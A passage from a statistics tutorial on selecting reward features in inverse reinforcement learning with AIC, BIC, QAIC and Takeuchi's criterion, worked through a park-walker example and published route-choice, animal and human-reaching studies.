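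ln p(data) ≈ ln L − (k/2) ln n + [ln π(ŵ) + (k/2) ln 2π − ½ ln|I|],

where |I| is the determinant of I. The terms in square brackets stay about the same size as the data accumulate, so Schwarz dropped them. Multiplying what remains by −2 gives

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L.

The ln n in BIC comes from how precisely the data determine each weight. They confine it to a range whose width shrinks like 1/√n, so the share of the prior that fits well shrinks at the same rate, and the logarithm of 1/√n is −½ ln n.

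BIC is convenient because it drops the bracketed terms, so the analyst doesn't have to state a prior. But dropping them can determine which feature set is chosen in close cases, such as the flower bed, where the marginal likelihood is easy to calculate. If the prior makes every avoidance rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, the data favour leaving the flower bed out by 1.1 to 1. If the prior is instead a normal distribution for the weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the data favour including the flower bed by 1.4 to 1.

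With n = 300, BIC implies odds of 2.3 to 1 for leaving out the flower-bed feature. Kass and Wasserman showed in 1995 that BIC corresponds roughly to a prior carrying as much information as a single observation. For the flower-bed weight, that prior has a standard deviation of about 3.5, so it would be quite ordinary under this prior for walkers to avoid flower beds 97 times in 100, or to seek them out as often. An analyst who expects mild preferences about flower beds has good reason to think BIC's penalty is too heavy here.

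### The scores for the walker

Twice the gain in ln L is 38.55 for length, 4.03 for the flower bed and 0.36 for the fence. Adding a feature lowers AIC if this number is above 2. It lowers BIC if the number is above ln 300 = 5.70, counting each of the 300 choices as one observation, as in the table.

| Feature set | k | −2 ln L | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 415.89 | 415.89 | 415.89 |
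| Fence | 1 | 415.53 | 417.53 | 421.23 |
| Flower bed | 1 | 411.86 | 413.86 | 417.56 |
| Flower bed, fence | 2 | 411.50 | 415.50 | 422.91 |
| Length | 1 | 377.34 | 379.34 | **383.04** |
| Length, fence | 2 | 376.98 | 380.98 | 388.39 |
| Length, flower bed | 2 | 373.31 | **377.31** | 384.72 |
| All three | 3 | 372.95 | 378.95 | 390.06 |

Both criteria select length and reject the fence. They disagree about the flower bed, which AIC keeps and BIC drops.

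With more data, AIC and BIC would both keep the flower-bed feature if the walker went on avoiding flower beds 60 per cent of the time. Each flower-bed choice adds 0.040 on average to twice the log-likelihood gain, so AIC keeps the feature from about 50 such choices onwards. BIC's threshold grows only logarithmically with the number of choices. If the three kinds of choice stay equally common, BIC keeps the feature from about 152 flower-bed choices, or 456 choices in all.

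With very large samples, both criteria keep features that hardly matter. Given 73,493 flower-bed choices, AIC would keep the feature at an avoidance rate of 50.3 per cent and BIC at 50.7 per cent. In samples this large, the size of a feature's weight is more informative than whether the feature was selected.

Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Including the world's transition probabilities would shift every score by the same amount, and recording twice as many walks would roughly double every score. The set with the lowest score can still be a poor model. For example, if the walker mainly followed the shade and nobody had recorded shade, one of these eight sets would still have the lowest score.

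For AIC, analysts usually interpret a difference Δ using exp(−Δ/2), the relative likelihood of the worse model. It is 0.37 for a difference of 2 and 0.007 for a difference of 10, so many analysts still consider a model 2 points behind the leader but discard one 10 points behind. Akaike weights are these same factors, rescaled to add up to 1. For BIC, Δ gives approximate odds of exp(Δ/2) to 1 for the better model, which is 2.7 to 1 for a difference of 2 and 148 to 1 for a difference of 10. Raftery's 1995 scale labels BIC differences below 2 weak, from 2 to 6 positive, from 6 to 10 strong, and above 10 very strong. The flower bed's changing odds show that these figures can mislead if taken too literally when the difference is small.

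When feature sets are nested, adding a useless feature can raise AIC by at most 2, because the fit can't get worse. The full set is 1.64 behind the leader, which is the 2-point penalty for adding the fence minus a 0.36-point improvement in fit. Chance could easily explain an improvement that small, so the full set's score comes entirely from the other two features.

The flower bed is a borderline case by these standards. Adding it improves AIC by 2.03 but worsens BIC by 1.68. Adding length improves both by more than 30 points, so it would stay in the feature set under any reasonable penalty.

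### Which criterion to prefer

Repeating the experiment many times shows the drawback of each penalty. Suppose the walker really avoids flower beds 60 per cent of the time and ignores fences, and the observer records 100 choices about flower beds and 100 about fences in each repetition.

| How often the analyst | Using AIC | Using BIC |
|---|---|---|
| keeps the flower bed (correctly) | 70% | 38% |
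| keeps the fence (wrongly) | 13% | 2% |

As the observer watches for longer, BIC's chance of keeping the fence falls towards zero, while AIC's settles at about 16 per cent. Statisticians call a criterion consistent if its probability of picking the smallest true model approaches 1 as the data grow. When a true model is among the candidates, BIC is consistent and AIC is not. Schwarz argued in his 1978 paper that, under his assumptions, Akaike's criterion could not be optimal in large samples.

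Defenders of AIC such as Burnham and Anderson reject these assumptions. They argue that real processes have endless small influences, so no candidate is exactly true and a consistent criterion has no true model to select. They therefore care about how well the selected model predicts. Shibata proved around 1980 that when the truth is more complex than every candidate, AIC's choice predicts about as well as the best candidate in large samples, under suitable conditions. BIC doesn't have this property, because its heavier penalty can exclude many features that have small effects but improve prediction.

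A true feature isn't always worth including for prediction either. Having to estimate the flower-bed weight lowers the log-likelihood of the next 300 choices by about half a unit. If the walker avoids flower beds 60 per cent of the time, including the feature raises it by about 2.0 units, which more than makes up for the loss. At 52 per cent the gain is only 0.08, so the model without the flower bed predicts better, even though the walker slightly dislikes treading on flowers. The gain and loss are equal at about 55 per cent.

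Yang showed in 2005 that no criterion can combine the strengths of AIC and BIC in linear regression. Any consistent criterion has a worse worst-case prediction error than AIC, and this disadvantage persists however much data is available. To be sure of eventually rejecting useless features, a criterion must keep raising its threshold as the data grows, and it will then miss some real effects near the threshold that would have improved its predictions.

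AIC and BIC also disagree in practice. *Active inference and the two-step task* compared two families of models on data from an experiment in which people make two choices in sequence. One family used active inference, a theory in which people act partly to reduce their uncertainty, and the other used a hybrid form of reinforcement learning. On two data sets, both criteria favoured active inference, with estimated probabilities between 0.82 and 0.89. On the other three, AIC gave the hybrid model probabilities of 0.57, 0.50 and 0.59, while BIC gave active inference 0.68, 0.66 and 0.65. Both criteria were applied to the same choices and fitted models, so the differences came only from their penalties.

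For choosing reward features, AIC seems better when the aim is to predict the demonstrator in familiar surroundings, because a short list of features probably doesn't contain every influence on a person's walk. BIC is more attractive when a false feature would waste money, for instance because someone will pay to collect data on it in every new park. But BIC's consistency depends on unlimited data and a complete list of candidates, and an IRL analyst rarely has either. It is sensible to compute both criteria and treat any feature on which they disagree as unsettled. The flower bed is one such feature, and the observer could settle it by recording more choices that involve one.

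### Published comparisons of reward specifications

Few published IRL studies choose reward features with AIC or BIC. The closest comparisons come from transport research that uses the recursive logit model of route choice. *Limitations of Recursive Logit for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Koch and Dugundji, 2021) describes this model as a form of IRL.

The most useful study is *Comparing Regret Minimization and Utility Maximization for Route Choice* by Mai, Frejinger and Bastin (2015). They fitted seven models to 1,832 car trips in the Swedish city of Borlänge, on a network of 7,459 road links. The basic model has four features: travel time, left turns, U-turns and a constant for each link, which penalises routes with many crossings. A fifth feature, link size, corrects for routes that share links. Two of the models also let the amount of randomness vary between links.

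The remaining three models replace reward with regret, which a traveller feels when a rejected link is better than the chosen one on some feature. They use almost the same features but combine them differently.

Mai and colleagues also tested each model on trips not used to fit it. They split the data at random 40 times, each time fitting the model to 80 per cent of the trips and computing the average negative log-probability of the rest. Lower values are better. The AIC and BIC columns below are calculated from their log-likelihoods, counting each trip as one observation.

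| Model | k | ln L | AIC | BIC | Held-out loss per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four features | 4 | −6303.9 | 12,615.8 | 12,637.9 | 3.39 |
| Four features and link size | 5 | −6045.6 | 12,101.2 | 12,128.8 | 3.25 |
| Four features, varying randomness | 7 | −6187.9 | 12,389.8 | 12,428.4 | 3.36 |
| Four features and link size, varying randomness | 8 | −5952.0 | 11,920.0 | 11,964.1 | 3.20 |
| Generalised regret | 8 | −7931.6 | 15,879.2 | 15,923.3 | 4.46 |
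| Averaged regret | 12 | −5661.6 | 11,347.2 | 11,413.4 | 3.31 |
| Extended regret | 12 | −5500.4 | 11,024.8 | 11,091.0 | 3.00 |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison of feature sets because they differ only in link size. Adding link size lowers AIC by 514.6 and BIC by 509.1. The log-likelihood rises by 0.14 per trip and the held-out loss falls by the same amount, so almost all of the improvement carried over to new trips. This probably doesn't mean that drivers care about link size, since the researchers computed it from the other four features to correct a known weakness in the model's predictions.

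The gaps between the seven models are so large that AIC and BIC rank them identically. Both put averaged regret second, more than 550 points ahead of the best reward-based model, but it comes fourth on held-out trips. Its loss per trip is 3.09 on the data used to fit it and 3.31 on held-out trips. Fitting 12 parameters to 1,832 trips should account for less than 0.01 of that 0.22 difference. Extended regret has the same number of parameters, and its loss is 3.00 on both sets of trips.

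The fitted parameters offer a likely explanation. The averaged-regret model's weight on U-turns is −7.32 with a standard error of 65.32, so the data barely determine it. Another parameter sits at the edge of its permitted range, and the destination constant is 99.99, which suggests it reached a limit of 100. AIC's derivation assumes that none of these problems occur. The optimiser may also have failed on some of the 40 training samples, since the regret models needed 300 to 500 iterations to converge, compared with about 30 for the others. In either case, an analyst using only AIC would have badly overrated this model.

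In a second application, *Learning Large-Scale Dynamic Discrete Choice Models of Spatio-Temporal Preferences* inferred the preferences of migratory herders in Ethiopia from three years of their movements, using satellite and survey data. The aim was to simulate how herders would respond to changes in climate, resources or access to land. The paper reports that its dynamic discrete choice approach "considerably outperforms other approaches" on the Ethiopian data, which is evidence for the modelling approach but doesn't establish which features belong in a herder's reward.

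Among IRL studies, *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) comes closer to the methods described here. It models mice that switch between several reward functions, or "intentions", such as a "tired" one that sends a mouse back to the entrance of a maze. For nine mice in a learning task, the researchers compared different numbers of intentions using both BIC and the log-likelihood of held-out data, keeping the inputs to each reward function fixed. The same BIC calculation would work for comparing feature sets.

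Other researchers judge a reward by its predictions alone. In *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021) used distance and travel time as features to model drivers passing 272 sensors in Fortaleza, Brazil. After adjusting the features to comparable scales, they estimated a weight of 13.67 on time and less than 0.0001 on distance. Their model predicted the next sensor correctly 69.6 per cent of the time on held-out trips when it used past data on likely destinations. Guessing the sensor with the shortest travel time was right 58.7 per cent of the time.

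A table of how often drivers went from each sensor to each other sensor did better still, at 74.1 per cent, but it has 272 × 271 = 73,712 possible transitions to estimate. AIC's penalty would be about 147,000 points for the table and 4 for the two-weight reward, whereas held-out accuracy can be calculated without counting parameters. The near-zero weight on distance suggests that distance could be dropped, and refitting with time alone would give the comparison of feature sets that AIC requires. But Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues restricted both weights to be zero or more, so the usual 2-point penalty for distance would be too large.

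The two IRL papers that deal most directly with feature selection use neither criterion. Qu and colleagues measure how badly a reward fits by the policy gradient, which indicates how much the demonstrator could still gain by behaving differently, and add their own complexity penalty. Baimukashev and colleagues select features by how strongly they correlate with the probabilities of the demonstrated trajectories. One reason for not using AIC or BIC may be that many popular IRL methods don't produce a usable likelihood. Another is that researchers who test on simulated tasks know the true reward and can score a trained agent against it. An analyst studying a real walker doesn't know the true reward, so a likelihood-based criterion is more useful there than in most published experiments.

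## Counting parameters and observations in demonstrations

In a textbook regression, k is the number of coefficients and n is the number of data rows. Both are harder to count in IRL. A reward can contain weights that no amount of recorded behaviour would determine, and 300 recorded choices may provide much less evidence than 300 independent ones. AIC uses k and BIC uses both k and n, so a miscount can change which features the analyst selects.

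### Weights that behaviour cannot determine

Suppose the observer adds walking time to the candidate features, and the walker keeps a steady pace of two minutes per unit of length. Time is then always twice length, so a weight of −1.386 on length predicts the same choices as a weight of −0.693 on time. Any mixture in which the length weight plus twice the time weight equals −1.386 also predicts the same choices, so the data determine only that sum.

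A weight is identifiable if the demonstrations could in principle determine its value, and k should count only the quantities they can determine. Here k is 1, but a program that counts weights would report 2, which raises AIC by 2 and BIC by 5.70 without changing the model's predictions. The extra penalty does little harm if length alone is also a candidate, because the smaller set then scores better. It matters more when duplicates are included only as a group, for example when the analyst compares five overlapping measures of distance with two measures of scenery.

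Some features add nothing even though they duplicate no other feature. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′).

This change is known as potential-based shaping. Kang substitutes Q(s, a) + Φ(s) into the soft Bellman equations to prove that it doesn't change behaviour. The value of each next state rises by Φ(s′), which cancels the last term of the new reward and leaves an extra Φ(s) for every action in state s. Because every action gains the same amount, their probabilities don't change. Kang also cites the economists Magnac and Thesmar for the converse, that with the transitions and discount factor fixed, two rewards produce the same policy only if they differ by a shaping term.

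A shaping term can look like a sensible feature. If Φ is the distance to the park gate and γ is 1, the feature is the progress a step makes towards the gate. If the walker starts 10 units away and always finishes at the gate, every route makes 10 units of progress in total, so the weight on progress cancels out of the probabilities. With γ slightly below 1, undiscounted progress no longer cancels exactly, and the data determine its weight, but only very loosely. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the objective is flat in shaping directions. An analyst can often spot such a direction by refitting from several sets of initial weights, because the fitted weights change while ln L stays the same.

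At the extreme, a reward may have a separate weight for each state-action pair. With 10 states and 3 actions that makes 30 weights, but Φ can take any value in each state, so behaviour determines at most 20. The policy also has 20 free probabilities, two per state.

Data from a different environment can raise k, but more data of the same kind won't. In a hilly park, where uphill paths take longer, time is not proportional to length, so the pooled recordings from both parks would identify both weights. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove more generally that observing entropy-regularised demonstrators with the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, identifies the reward up to a constant.

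Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study perfectly optimal agents and separate two sources of ambiguity about the reward. The first is that a reward can be rescaled or have a constant added to it, and no experiment can remove this ambiguity. The second comes from observing the agent in too few environments, and a learner that can choose the environments could eliminate it with a small number of experiments.

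### Temperature and discounting

Many IRL programs make a route's probability proportional to exp(reward / T), where the temperature T sets how random the demonstrator's choices are. Only the ratio of the weights to T affects the predictions. A length weight of −1.386 at T = 1 and one of −2.772 at T = 2 give the same predictions, so we can't tell from the demonstrations whether a walker has a stronger preference about length and chooses more randomly, or has a weaker preference and chooses less randomly.

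Analysts usually fix the temperature T at 1. They could instead fix the length weight at −1, which gives T = 0.72 and a flower-bed weight of −0.29. Either way, the model with length and the flower bed has two parameters, although a program that estimates both weights and T will report three. Temperatures add to the parameter count k when several people share the same weights but differ in how randomly they choose. Five such walkers need four extra parameters, because only one of the five temperatures can be fixed by convention.

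The discount factor γ counts as a parameter if it changes the predictions and the analyst either estimates it or tries several values and keeps the best. In the park it doesn't change the predictions. In longer tasks, whether it does depends on how flexible the reward is. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for every reward compatible with a policy π. At temperature 1, each such reward is ln π(a | s) plus a shaping term. When the shaping term is zero, the reward reproduces the policy at any discount factor. The demonstrations therefore can't determine γ if the reward has a free weight for every state and action. They usually can if the reward uses a short list of features, because a few weights can't reproduce the effect of a different γ everywhere.

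### Finding k from the Fisher information

The analyst doesn't have to find these redundancies by inspection. The Fisher information is a matrix that measures how sharply the log-likelihood bends as the weights change. For maximum entropy IRL with predictable outcomes, differentiating ln L twice gives

I(w) = N × Cov[φ(τ)],

the number of trajectories times the covariance matrix of the feature counts, taken over the trajectories the model generates from a given starting point to a given destination. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent directions in which the feature counts vary, and that is the k to use.

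Each of the walker's choices contributes p(1 − p) to the matrix entry for the feature on which its routes differ, where p is the fitted probability of either route. The entry is 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 for length, 24 for the flower bed and 24.9 for the fence. All other entries are zero, so the rank is 3. Adding time as a feature, at two minutes per unit of length, turns the entry for length into a block with rows (16, 32) and (32, 64). The second row is twice the first, so the block has rank 1 and the full matrix still has rank 3. Adding progress towards the gate would add a row of zeros.

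*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the undetermined directions do not depend on the weights. The analyst can therefore compute the rank with all weights at zero, before fitting anything.

When outcomes are partly random, feature counts also vary by luck. Minutes of rain differ from walk to walk, but the walker can't influence them, so her behaviour reveals nothing about their weight. The correct matrix replaces the counts with F(s, a), the discounted feature totals that the model expects after action a in state s:

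I(w) = Σ Cov[F(s, a)],

where the sum runs over the recorded states and each covariance is taken across the actions available there. Rain has the same expected total after every action, so it contributes zero.

Because of rounding errors, a computed matrix rarely has an eigenvalue (the amount of information in one independent direction) of exactly zero. It helps to put the features on comparable scales, then look for eigenvalues many orders of magnitude below the largest. If an eigenvalue is small but not just a rounding error, the data barely determine the corresponding weight. That weight still counts towards k, but the large-sample argument behind AIC becomes less trustworthy.

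Control engineers use a similar test for demonstrators who behave optimally. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018) build a "recovery matrix" from part of a trajectory and the candidate features. If the matrix's rank is one less than its number of columns, the weights can be recovered up to scale, and extra observations tend to raise the rank. The test can fail because optimal behaviour is sometimes uninformative. In *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025) give the example of an agent that always chooses a control of zero, which is optimal whether the cost is the control squared or its fourth power. A maximum entropy demonstrator would reveal which cost applies, because its deviations from zero would follow a different pattern under each.

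### Weights that change during a movement

Allowing weights to vary over time multiplies k. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied people reaching from a chair to touch a vertical bar. They described each reach by seven candidate costs, such as joint acceleration, joint torque and energy. They split each reach into 1, 6 or 8 equal segments, each with its own seven weights. For each of five starting postures, they fitted the weights to ten of one person's reaches and tested them on that person's other ten reaches and on 20 reaches by another person. The errors are in degrees of joint angle, averaged over postures.

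| Segments | Weights per posture | Error on fitted reaches | Error on the same person's other reaches | Error on another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10.41 | 10.88 | 11.45 |
| 6 | 42 | 6.43 | 7.71 | 7.87 |
| 8 | 56 | 5.60 | 7.02 | 8.19 |

Going from one segment to six improved results on all three tests. Going from six to eight improved them for the first person but made predictions for the second slightly worse, perhaps because the extra weights captured personal habits. The last column covers only one person, so the difference could also be due to chance.

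Those last two segments add 14 weights per posture, so including them would lower AIC only if ln L rose by more than 14 over ten reaches. AICc can't be used if each reach is one observation, because its denominator, n − k − 1, is negative with 10 reaches and 42 weights. The study also has no suitable ln L, because it normalised probabilities using only the latest trajectory its program had generated, which leaves out almost every alternative.

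In a follow-up, *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) used one segment for every two recorded time points. A reach recorded at 50 points would have 25 segments and 175 weights, and a faster camera would add more of both. They fitted 15 people in three ways: separate weights for each person and posture, separate weights for each person, and one set for everybody. Averaged over the five postures, the errors were 9.7, 12.5 and 12.5 degrees respectively, compared with 15.7 for an earlier study's fixed weights. (The paper gives an overall error of 11.17 for both the second and third designs, which doesn't match its posture-by-posture figures.) The shared set has a fifteenth as many weights as the person-specific design and predicts about as well, so any penalty on k would favour it.

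The candidate costs also overlap. Hand speed, joint speed and a "geodesic" cost are computed from squared joint velocities, so they tend to rise and fall together. The earlier study concluded that energy dominates, but both papers found that joint acceleration does. The 2026 paper suggests that the energy explanation "may simply not be identifiable", because many combinations of costs fit equally badly when prediction errors are that large.

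Time-varying rewards also allow more shaping, because Φ can be a different function at every time step, as Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) show in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*. With 10 states, 3 actions and 20 steps, a fully flexible reward has 600 numbers, of which behaviour determines at most 400. To choose among the rewards compatible with the behaviour, Shehab and colleagues look for the one that changes least often or uses the fewest features. If the times at which the weights change are also fitted to the data, counting only the weights makes k too small.

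### What counts as an observation

Suppose the 300 observations in the park data come from 30 walks, with ten choices on each. Then n could be either 300 or 30. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* counts independent trajectories, and Wang and colleagues likewise assume independence between trials but not within them. Belomestny and colleagues treat the demonstrations as one long chain of state–action pairs and count the pairs, while allowing for dependence between them.

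If the model is right, it is reasonable to count each choice as an observation. Where the walker stands depends on her earlier choices, but the likelihood uses the probability of each choice given where she stands, so the information adds up choice by choice. Forced moves don't count, because an action with no alternative has probability 1 and adds nothing to the log-likelihood. Recording her position ten times a second also doesn't mean she makes ten decisions a second.

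Choices are not independent when something outside the model persists from one to the next. If the walker is late, for example, she may cut across several flower beds in a row. The same problem arises when the recordings come from different people, because each person's choices reflect that person's tastes. If the aim is to learn about walkers in general, 300 choices by three people are closer to three observations than to 300.

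The choice of n can change which features BIC selects. With n = 300, BIC dropped the flower bed. With n = 30, the penalty per weight falls from 5.70 to 3.40, and the scores are 380.74 for length alone and 380.11 with the flower bed added, so BIC now keeps the flower bed. The selection changes at n = 56.

Schwarz's derivation doesn't determine which n is right, because counting walks instead of choices changes the penalty by ln 10 per weight, and BIC already ignores constants of that size. The two counts imply different priors, however. Counting choices gives the wide prior described earlier, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 on the flower-bed weight. Counting walks reduces that to 1.1, so about two-thirds of walkers would avoid flower beds between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. That seems more believable, which is a decent argument for n = 30.

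Reducing n doesn't account for dependence, though. It makes BIC more lenient, when dependent data should make an analyst more cautious. With three people and n = 3, the penalty would be 1.10 per weight, lower than AIC's. The fit term, ln L, still adds up 300 log-probabilities as if they were independent, so it needs correcting as well as the penalty.

### Discounting the fit for dependence

Suppose each walk involved only one kind of choice, so that the 100 flower-bed choices come from ten walks. On those walks, she avoided the flower bed 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3 times out of ten. The total is still 60, but she seems to have careful and careless days. If the choices were independent, the number of avoidances per walk would have a variance of 10 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.4. The observed variance is 6.0, which is 2.5 times as large.

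The 100 choices therefore have an effective sample size of about 40, meaning they carry about as much information as 40 independent choices. For a single long recording, a similar calculation uses the correlation ρ between the model's errors on successive choices. If the correlation decays geometrically, the variance of an average grows by a factor of about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 2.5 when ρ is 0.43.

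The quasi-likelihood AIC, or QAIC, divides the log-likelihood by this inflation factor, written ĉ:

QAIC = 2k − 2 ln L / ĉ.

Lebreton and colleagues introduced QAIC in 1992 for studies of marked animals, where individuals often don't live or die independently. Analysts normally estimate ĉ once, from the largest candidate model, and use it for every candidate. If ĉ is 2.5 throughout the park data, the improvement in −2 ln L from adding the flower bed feature falls from 4.03 to 1.61. This is below the threshold of 2, so QAIC drops the feature.

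| Criterion | Flower bed's gain | Gain needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 4.03 | 2.00 | Keep |
| BIC, n = 300 | 4.03 | 5.70 | Drop |
| BIC, n = 30 | 4.03 | 3.40 | Keep |
| QAIC, ĉ = 2.5 | 1.61 | 2.00 | Drop |
| BIC, n = 30, with ln L divided by 2.5 | 1.61 | 3.40 | Drop |

Length passes all five tests and the fence fails all five.

The inflation factor, ĉ, is uncertain. If the choices were independent, variation this large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, so some dependence is likely. But QAIC would keep the flower-bed feature if ĉ were below 2.01, and ten walks are too few to reliably distinguish 2.0 from 2.5. The calculation also requires repeated choices within a group, because a single yes-or-no choice can't show extra variation. If the observer knew why careful and careless days differ, for instance because she had noted when the walker was late, adding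 that reason to the model would be better.

### Takeuchi's criterion

QAIC assumes that dependence inflates the uncertainty of every weight by the same factor. Takeuchi's criterion allows for misspecification more generally, by replacing AIC's count of weights with a quantity estimated from the data:

TIC = 2 tr(J⁻¹K) − 2 ln L.

J is the curvature of the log-likelihood at the fitted weights, written H in the derivation of AIC. K measures how much the gradient of the log-likelihood varies between independent units of data. To compute K, the analyst multiplies each unit's gradient by its own transpose to form a matrix, then adds up the matrices. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

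The formula follows from the earlier argument that ln L overstates performance by the average of d·Jd, where d is the error in the fitted weights. When the model is misspecified, d has covariance J⁻¹KJ⁻¹, so this average is tr(J⁻¹K). If the model is correct, J and K are equal in large samples, so the trace is k.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the same trace under the name "effective dimension". For IRL that matches feature counts, the effective dimension equals the number of weights (at temperature 1) when the model is correct and outcomes are predictable. When outcomes are random, it can be larger even if the model is correct, because chance affects the observed feature counts. Matching feature counts may therefore require a penalty larger than 2k when outcomes are random.

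For the flower bed, J is 24. If the analyst treats every choice as a separate unit, K is also 24, the trace is 1, and the penalty is the usual 2. To account for the dependence between choices, the analyst can use walks as units instead. The gradient for each walk is then the observed number of crossings minus the expected four, and the squares of the ten gradients sum to 54. The trace is 54/24 = 2.25, so the penalty is 4.5. (The trace is slightly below 2.5 because the variance calculation divided by nine instead of ten.) The gain is only 4.03, so Takeuchi's criterion also drops the flower bed.

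K is hard to estimate, which weakens the method. A variance computed from ten walks has a standard error of nearly half its value, so a trace of 2.25 could easily have come out near 1 or above 3. The number of entries in K grows roughly with the square of the number of weights. For the reaching model with 56 weights, K has 1,596 distinct entries to estimate from ten reaches. Inverting J then magnifies the errors in directions the data barely determine. For these reasons, Burnham and Anderson generally recommend ordinary AIC or AICc when the candidates fit reasonably well. Takeuchi's criterion is more useful with hundreds of independent trajectories and few weights.

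### What to report

Alongside the scores, an analyst should report the rank used for k, any weights or temperatures fixed by convention, and the numbers of choices, trajectories and people. The analyst should also report BIC with n as the number of choices and again with n as the number of independent units, and give ĉ with the grouping used to estimate it. If a feature's selection depends on n or ĉ, the analyst should report the feature as unsettled and give its fitted weight with a standard error that allows for dependence. For the flower bed, the weight is −0.41 with a standard error of 0.32, whereas treating the choices as independent would have given a standard error of 0.20.

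## Searching among many candidate features

With three candidate features, an analyst can fit all eight feature sets. Each feature is either in or out, so p candidates give 2^p sets, and 20 candidates give 1,048,576. Each set needs its own IRL fit. Fitting them all would take about two years at one minute per fit, or about 120 years at one hour per fit, the time that the 14-parameter model of cyclists' routes took. Fitting only some of the sets saves time but can miss the best one. Comparing many sets also makes it more likely that one of them scores well by chance.

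### Exhaustive, forward and backward search

Exhaustive search finds the set with the lowest score. It doesn't always have to fit every set, because a feature set never fits better than a larger set that contains it. In the park, the flower bed and the fence together give −2 ln L = 411.50, so no set without length can have an AIC below 411.50. Length alone has an AIC of 379.34, so fitting the flower bed and the fence together rules out four of the eight sets. Furnival and Wilson made this shortcut popular for regression in 1974. It works well when a few features are indispensable and poorly when many features each matter a little.

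Forward search starts with no features and adds whichever one lowers the score most, until no addition helps. Backward search starts with all the features and removes them one at a time in the same way. With 20 candidates, each search needs at most 211 fits. In the park, both searches select length and the flower bed under AIC, as exhaustive search does.

Forward search can miss features that are useful only together. Suppose that in another park the walker always chooses between a short sunny route and a long shady one. In 50 choices the shady route is 4 units longer and has 5 more minutes of shade, and she takes it 37 times. In another 50 it is 5 units longer and has 4 more minutes of shade, and she takes it 13 times. A reward with both features fits these choices well, with weights of −1.05 on length and 1.05 on shade, and raises twice the log-likelihood by 24.0. Either feature alone raises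 it by only 0.28, because her dislike of distance and her liking for shade almost cancel. Forward search under AIC needs a gain of 2, so it stops with no features, while backward search finds the pair.

Backward search has trouble with overlapping features. Suppose the walker cares only about time, and the candidates are time, distance and climb, any two of which almost determine the third. Removing any one of them hardly changes the fit, so chance largely determines which is removed first. If it is time, the search must keep both distance and climb to replace it, when time alone would have been enough. Backward search also starts with the full set, which is the hardest to fit and the most likely to have weights that the data barely determine. Running both searches and comparing the results takes little extra work and can expose some of these errors, though both searches can select the same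 wrong features.

A forward search can avoid most of its fits by using the score test to estimate the gain from adding each candidate feature. At the current weights, let g be the candidate's observed count minus its expected count, and let v be the part of its variance that the features already in the model don't explain. Twice the gain is roughly g²/v. In the park example, with no features in the model, v is 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 for each candidate.

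| Feature | g | g²/v | Actual gain in 2 ln L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 30 | 36.00 | 38.55 |
| Flower bed | 10 | 4.00 | 4.03 |
| Fence | 3 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

One fit is therefore enough to rank all the remaining candidates, and a search through 20 features needs at most 21 fits. The approximation is least accurate for strong features, but the error rarely matters there. The analyst should still score the top candidates with full fits.

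Before searching, it also helps to remove candidates whose weights the data can't determine. econirl's documentation describes a simulated taxi on a grid in which two of three features, a penalty per step and a distance, took the same value for every action in a state. Their weights could drift during maximum causal entropy IRL, and in one of three repetitions the policy collapsed. The documentation recommends checking the rank of the differences in features between actions before fitting. Checking the rank of the Fisher information serves the same purpose and also covers features that differ only in later states. These checks use the options available to the demonstrator, not her choices, so they don't increase the influence of chance on the result.

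### How the search itself overfits

In large samples, the gain in 2 ln L from an irrelevant feature behaves like the square of a standard normal variable. AIC keeps the feature if this square is above 2, which happens with probability 0.157. This probability is tolerable for a single irrelevant feature, such as a painted fence. If the observer records 50 irrelevant and independent features, such as the colour of each gate and the number of pigeons, AIC keeps about 8 of them on average and at least one in 99.98 per cent of cases. With 300 choices, BIC keeps each irrelevant feature with probability 0.017, so it keeps about 0.85 of the 50 on average and at least one in 57 per cent of cases.

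Better search algorithms don't help here. When the features are independent, the decision to keep one doesn't depend on the others, so forward, backward and exhaustive search all keep the same useless features.

The selected set's AIC is also misleadingly low, because AIC's penalty doesn't correct for choosing the best-scoring of many sets. An irrelevant feature that AIC keeps raises 2 ln L by 3.6 on average, because AIC discards the ones with smaller gains. With 50 irrelevant candidates, the selected set's AIC is on average 12.9 points lower than the true set's. An analyst who followed the usual rule of thumb and discarded models with an AIC at least 10 points above the lowest would often discard the true set. On an equal amount of new data, −2 ln L would average 28.6 points worse for the selected set than for the true set.

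With many candidates, an irrelevant feature can also outscore one that reflects a real but modest preference. The flower bed's gain was 4.03. The best of 50 irrelevant features typically gains about 6.1 and beats the flower bed about 90 per cent of the time, so a forward search would usually add an irrelevant feature first.

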